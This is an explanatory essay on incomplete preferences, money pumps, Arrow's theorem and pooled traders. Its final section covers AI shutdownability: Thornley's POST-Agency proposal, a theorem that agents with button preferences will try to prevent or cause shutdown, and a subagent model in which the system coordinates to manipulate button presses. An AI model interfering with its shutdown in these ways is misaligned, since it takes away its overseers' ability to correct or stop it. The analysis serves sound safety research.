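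Whichever maximal plan she picks, some complete ranking fits it. For example, giving up only mushroom fits David's ranking, and giving up only anchovy fits John's. But avoiding the bad plan has not given her a complete ranking. Even if giving up only mushroom came with a side dish worth 0.1, raising its scores to 3.1 and 1.1, she would still not rank it against giving up both, which scores 2.25 and 2.5.

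Nora can carry out a plan more easily than the men can. When David loses the draw, he has to accept a pizza he likes less than the one he is holding. Nora does not prefer anchovy to pepperoni, so she never has to act against her preferences, but she does have to think ahead. She holds only one pizza each evening, and she can keep it without doing anything wrong. Keeping mushroom is part of the plan of giving up only anchovy, and keeping anchovy is part of the plan of giving up only mushroom. The mistake is being disposed to keep whichever one she holds. If she considers each offer only when it arrives, she could follow this worse policy for years without making a choice her preferences forbid.

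### What has to match

To move a conclusion about what John and David should do over to Nora, or the other way round, we need the two cases to match in five respects:

- The options. John and David can draw lots, and they can also pay each other. Nora may be able to draw lots, but she cannot compensate one of her utility functions with money taken from the other. If she values money, a payment counts on both.
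- The ranking of lotteries. Two agents can agree about every topping and still disagree about which random plans are improvements.
- The choice rule. The men lose because each vetoes trades. Nora loses in the same way only if she treats "no preference" as a reason to stay where she is.
- The standard of improvement. A contract has to leave each man better off than he would be without it. Nora only has to avoid plans that she ranks below another available plan.
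- The power to commit. The men need a court, a reputation or some other means of keeping each other to the deal. Nora needs only to form a plan and remember it.

Some results need fewer of these conditions. For example, an agent that follows the veto rule never trades its way to something worse than it had before. The proof uses only the ranking and the rule, so the result holds for Nora, the two men, and any other agent or group with the same ranking and rule.

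The condition on lotteries is easy to overlook because we often describe an agent by how it ranks outcomes. Wentworth and Petersen disagreed about how many subagents an agent with gaps should have. Petersen, following Bradley, wanted one for every coherent completion of the agent's preferences, while Wentworth thought it was enough to include as many as we need to reproduce the ranking. The choice makes no difference for toppings alone, but it does for random plans. Suppose Nora always gives up mushroom and gives up anchovy half the time. Her expected utility rises by 0.125 on David's numbers and by 0.5 on John's. Now suppose she also takes seriously a third function, which gives mushroom 1, pepperoni 1.5 and anchovy 3.5. On this function the plan lowers her expected utility by 0.125, because she gets anchovy less often, so she no longer prefers the plan to keeping what she has.

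If her set contains every function that fits her ranking of toppings, she prefers a plan to keeping only if the plan leaves her chance of anchovy unchanged and moves some probability from mushroom to pepperoni. The plan with the one-in-three draw meets this condition, but most of the other contracts that John and David might sign do not.

Beliefs raise a similar problem. Petersen uses a theorem by Bradley to represent many rational agents with incomplete preferences as sets of pairs, each containing a probability function and a desirability function. He then assumes settled probabilities for simplicity. A group whose members disagree about both facts and values has the same form, since each member supplies one pair. Alice and Bob, for instance, each expected 27 from betting the whole cake on its colour and only 20 from splitting it.

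A mother has to decide how to divide the cake between her daughter and her son before she sees it. She is torn over which child to put first, and unsure whether the cake has a 90% or a 10% chance of being red. If we pair her possible priorities and probabilities to match Alice and Bob, one pair favours the daughter and expects red, and the other favours the son and expects green. Giving the cake to the daughter if it is red and to the son if it is green then scores 27 on both pairs, so the mother should prefer this to splitting it.

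But the mother has no reason to expect red only when she favours her daughter. If we also include the two opposite combinations, the bet scores only 3 on each of them, because the favoured child then has just a 10% chance of getting the cake. Splitting still scores 20, so she has no preference between betting and splitting. Alice's beliefs go with her wishes because both are hers. The mother's uncertainty about the colour is unrelated to which child she favours, so she should not accept the argument that leads Alice and Bob to bet.

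### Treating one person's criteria as voters

In Arrow's proof, one person's criteria can take the place of the voters, because someone who judges options by several criteria also has to turn several rankings into one. In 1954 Kenneth May described three imaginary marriage partners to 62 college students by their intelligence, looks and wealth, and asked the students to choose between them two at a time. The rankings by these criteria followed the same pattern as Vera, Omar and Lena's rankings of the library sites, so each partner beat one of the others on two criteria out of three. Seventeen students chose in a circle, as they would have if each criterion had one vote.

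The philosopher Samir Okasha argued in 2011 that Arrow's theorem also bears on how scientists choose between theories. Thomas Kuhn had listed accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness as the marks of a good theory. If each criterion only ranks the rival theories, no rule for combining the rankings can satisfy all of Arrow's conditions. Either one criterion always overrides the others, some combinations of rankings produce a gap or a cycle in the overall ranking, or the rule breaks one of the other conditions.

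A choice between three jobs illustrates both the problem and the usual reply. The numbers measure, on one scale, how much a woman values each feature of each job.

| Job | Pay | Interest | Holidays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 | 5 | 1 | 16 |
| Orchestra | 3 | 8 | 2 | 13 |
| Teaching | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

If she uses only the order within each column and goes by majority, she gets a cycle. The orchestra beats law on interest and holidays, law beats teaching on pay and interest, and teaching beats the orchestra on pay and holidays. If she adds up the numbers, she ranks law first, the orchestra second and teaching third. She gets a complete, transitive ranking without a dictator because she uses the size of the differences, which Arrow's framework leaves out.

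Okasha discusses this kind of escape, which comes from Amartya Sen's work on how much information about welfare a social choice can use. The escape seems easier for one person than for a committee. Comparing the strength of Vera's preference with Omar's requires comparing two people's feelings, but the woman can ask herself how much pay she would give up for another week of holiday, since she would both lose the money and take the holiday. For scientific theories the escape is harder, because it is not obvious how much accuracy a given gain in simplicity is worth.

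Even for jobs, the comparison may be only rough. Suppose she is sure how pay compares with interest but thinks that holidays could count for anything from half to three times the numbers in the table. Law then beats the orchestra on every weighting, but teaching beats both on some weightings and loses to both on others. Her gaps follow the same pattern as Nora's, with law in place of pepperoni, the orchestra in place of mushroom and teaching in place of anchovy. So the reply to Arrow removes her gaps only to the extent that she can say how much each criterion counts, which the people in Raz's and Levi's examples cannot do.

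Two of Arrow's conditions also lose some appeal when criteria take the place of voters. A dictator on a committee is unfair to the other members, but a scientist who always prefers the more accurate theory, and considers simplicity only to break ties, may be unwise without being unfair to anyone. And a committee needs a rule that works for any opinions its members might have, whereas the woman does not need a rule for a world in which orchestras pay more than law firms. But if she compares enough jobs, she will still meet almost every combination of good and bad pay, interest and holidays, and she will need a way to rank them all.

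The proof therefore also applies to one person, but the case for its assumptions does not. May's students are some evidence that people sometimes treat criteria as voters. Most of the students did not make cyclic choices, though, and a student who weighed the criteria against each other would have had no reason to.

### Traders who share their winnings

So far we have asked whether a single agent inherits the problems of a group. We can also ask whether each member of a group must be rational in the usual sense if the group as a whole is. Suppose two traders with $1,000 each work separately, follow the same instructions and pool their money at the end. They want to maximize the expected logarithm of the total, a common goal for investors who want steady growth and fear ruin. Each can keep her money or make a trade that is equally likely to leave her with $1 or $10,000, and the two trades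 are independent.

Since the logarithm is hard to read, the table gives the certain total that the pair would value as highly as each plan.

| What the traders do | Equivalent certain total |
|---|---|
| Both keep their money | $2,000 |
| Both trade | about $1,414 |
| Each tosses her own coin to decide | about $2,362 |
| One coin decides for both | about $1,682 |
| One trades and the other keeps | about $3,318 |

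If both traders must have the same instructions, keeping is better than trading, but tossing a coin between the two is better than either. Independence rules this out. A trader who prefers keeping to trading should also prefer keeping to any gamble that might lead her to trade. Judged by her own choices, each trader therefore violates the axiom. Her ranking has no gaps, so incompleteness does not explain the violation.

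The pair's goal nevertheless satisfies independence. When a single coin decides for both traders, the result is worth less than keeping and more than trading, as the axiom requires. With separate coins, the pair has an even chance that exactly one of them trades, which is by far the best result for the pair. If the traders could talk, they would arrange this without coins. So a coin toss for one trader is not the same option as a coin toss for the pair, and the first condition in the list fails.

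We can see the same thing in the formula. If p(x) is the probability that a trader ends up with x, the pair's objective is

U(p) = Σ p(x₁) p(x₂) ln(x₁ + x₂),

where the sum covers every combination of results x₁ and x₂. In an expected utility, each probability appears once. Here each term contains two, because both traders draw from the same distribution.

Group size also affects how much risk each member should take. Suppose a trader can bet part of her wealth on a fair coin and get back three times her stake if she wins. Alone, she maximizes the expected logarithm of her wealth by betting 25% of it. With one partner who follows the same rule, each should bet about 46%. As the group grows, the best stake approaches 100%, since the winners' gains will almost certainly cover the losers' losses. It never reaches 100% in a finite group, because everyone might lose at once and leave the group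 with nothing.

An observer who saw only one trader might conclude that she was reckless or confused, when she is doing her part in a sensible plan. An observer can make the reverse mistake about John and David by taking them for one agent with a gap in its preferences, when each of them ranks all the options.

### An AI system with gaps about its own shutdown

Wentworth and Lorell wrote their essay in response to Thornley's plan to use incomplete preferences for AI safety. They concluded that designers would have to either give up the idea or find a way around the argument. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025), a later version of the plan, proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is a course of events that ends when the system shuts down. Such a system would rather do its job well for a week than badly for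 a week, but would have no preference between a week and a month. Indifference would not be enough, because an indifferent system would prefer the month if it were made slightly better, and would then have a reason to stop anyone from shutting it down after a week.

This worry rests on a theorem that Thornley proved and Thorstad (2026) sets out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. If an agent prefers what it expects to happen when the shutdown button is not pressed to what it expects when it is, the agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed, and if it has the opposite preference, it will try to get the button pressed. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent does not care, for its own sake, whether it has interfered with the button.

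Wentworth's simplified version of the proposal has two subagents. One ranks every outcome in which somebody presses the button above every outcome in which nobody does, and cares how well things go only if somebody presses it. The other does the reverse. Suppose there are two equally likely situations. In one, the outcome is worth 10 if somebody presses the button and 2 if nobody does, and in the other these values are swapped. Suppose also that each subagent assigns 0 to the outcomes it ranks lower. If the system leaves the button alone, people press it half the time in each situation, and each subagent expects 3. If the subagents instead agree to cause the pressing in the first situation and prevent it in the second, each expects 5. So if the system is a committee, it has a reason both to cause and to prevent button presses, which the designers wanted to avoid.

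On the other reading there are no subagents, and Thornley takes "no preference" to mean choosing at random rather than refusing to switch. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) train for this in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, using a reward that penalizes an agent for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length. Wentworth pointed out in the discussion with Petersen that random choice alone would not keep a system away from the button. But Thornley proves that the preference gaps, together with other conditions, imply Neutrality+, his term for maximizing expected utility while ignoring how likely each trajectory length is. Suppose the system is in the first situation and could give up 1 unit of value to make a pressing almost certain. The outcome would then be worth 9 instead of 10 if somebody presses the button, and 1 instead of 2 if nobody does. A system that ignores how likely each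 case is would count this as a loss either way and leave the button alone.

An agent like this may end up ranking nearly all the gambles it meets, since most of its actions leave some chance of shutdown at each possible time. Completing its preferences is therefore dangerous only if the resulting ranking would lead it to give something up to change when it shuts down.

The two readings differ less if the agent plans ahead. Judged before the agent knows which situation it will face, the scheme the subagents agreed on leaves the chance of a pressing at one half and replaces every outcome worth 2 with one of the same length worth 10. A single agent that ranks gambles by the chances of their outcomes would prefer this, for the same reason that Nora prefers the random plan. If it were also resolute, it would carry the scheme out. If it judged each action only when the time came, the loss from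 interfering would deter it. The fifth condition, the power to commit, therefore matters most here. But planning ahead is also one way an agent with gaps can protect itself from money pumps, so designers cannot simply remove it. In the discussion under his post, Petersen said that he had not yet worked out how his planning rule would interact with Thornley's other conditions.

Training could have a similar effect on a system that makes no commitments. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that an optimization process such as evolution or gradient descent, which developers use to train neural networks, might select in advance for preferences that do well later. If developers rewarded a system for its total results across both situations, training would favour the scheme. The penalty that Cullen and colleagues use would work against the scheme if developers applied it within each situation, where the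 scheme always produces the same length, but not if they applied it only to the overall mix, which the scheme leaves evenly balanced.

Gaps may not be the only way to get a system to accept shutdown. Thorstad describes a dog that would rather eat something it has found in the street but drops it when its owner asks. He explains this by distinguishing between what the dog prefers unconditionally and what it prefers given the request. He also argues that the proposed technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax", meaning that they make systems perform less well. One way this could happen is shown in the example with two situations, where a system that leaves the button alone gets an outcome worth 2 half the time, although it could have had 10 every time by interfering.
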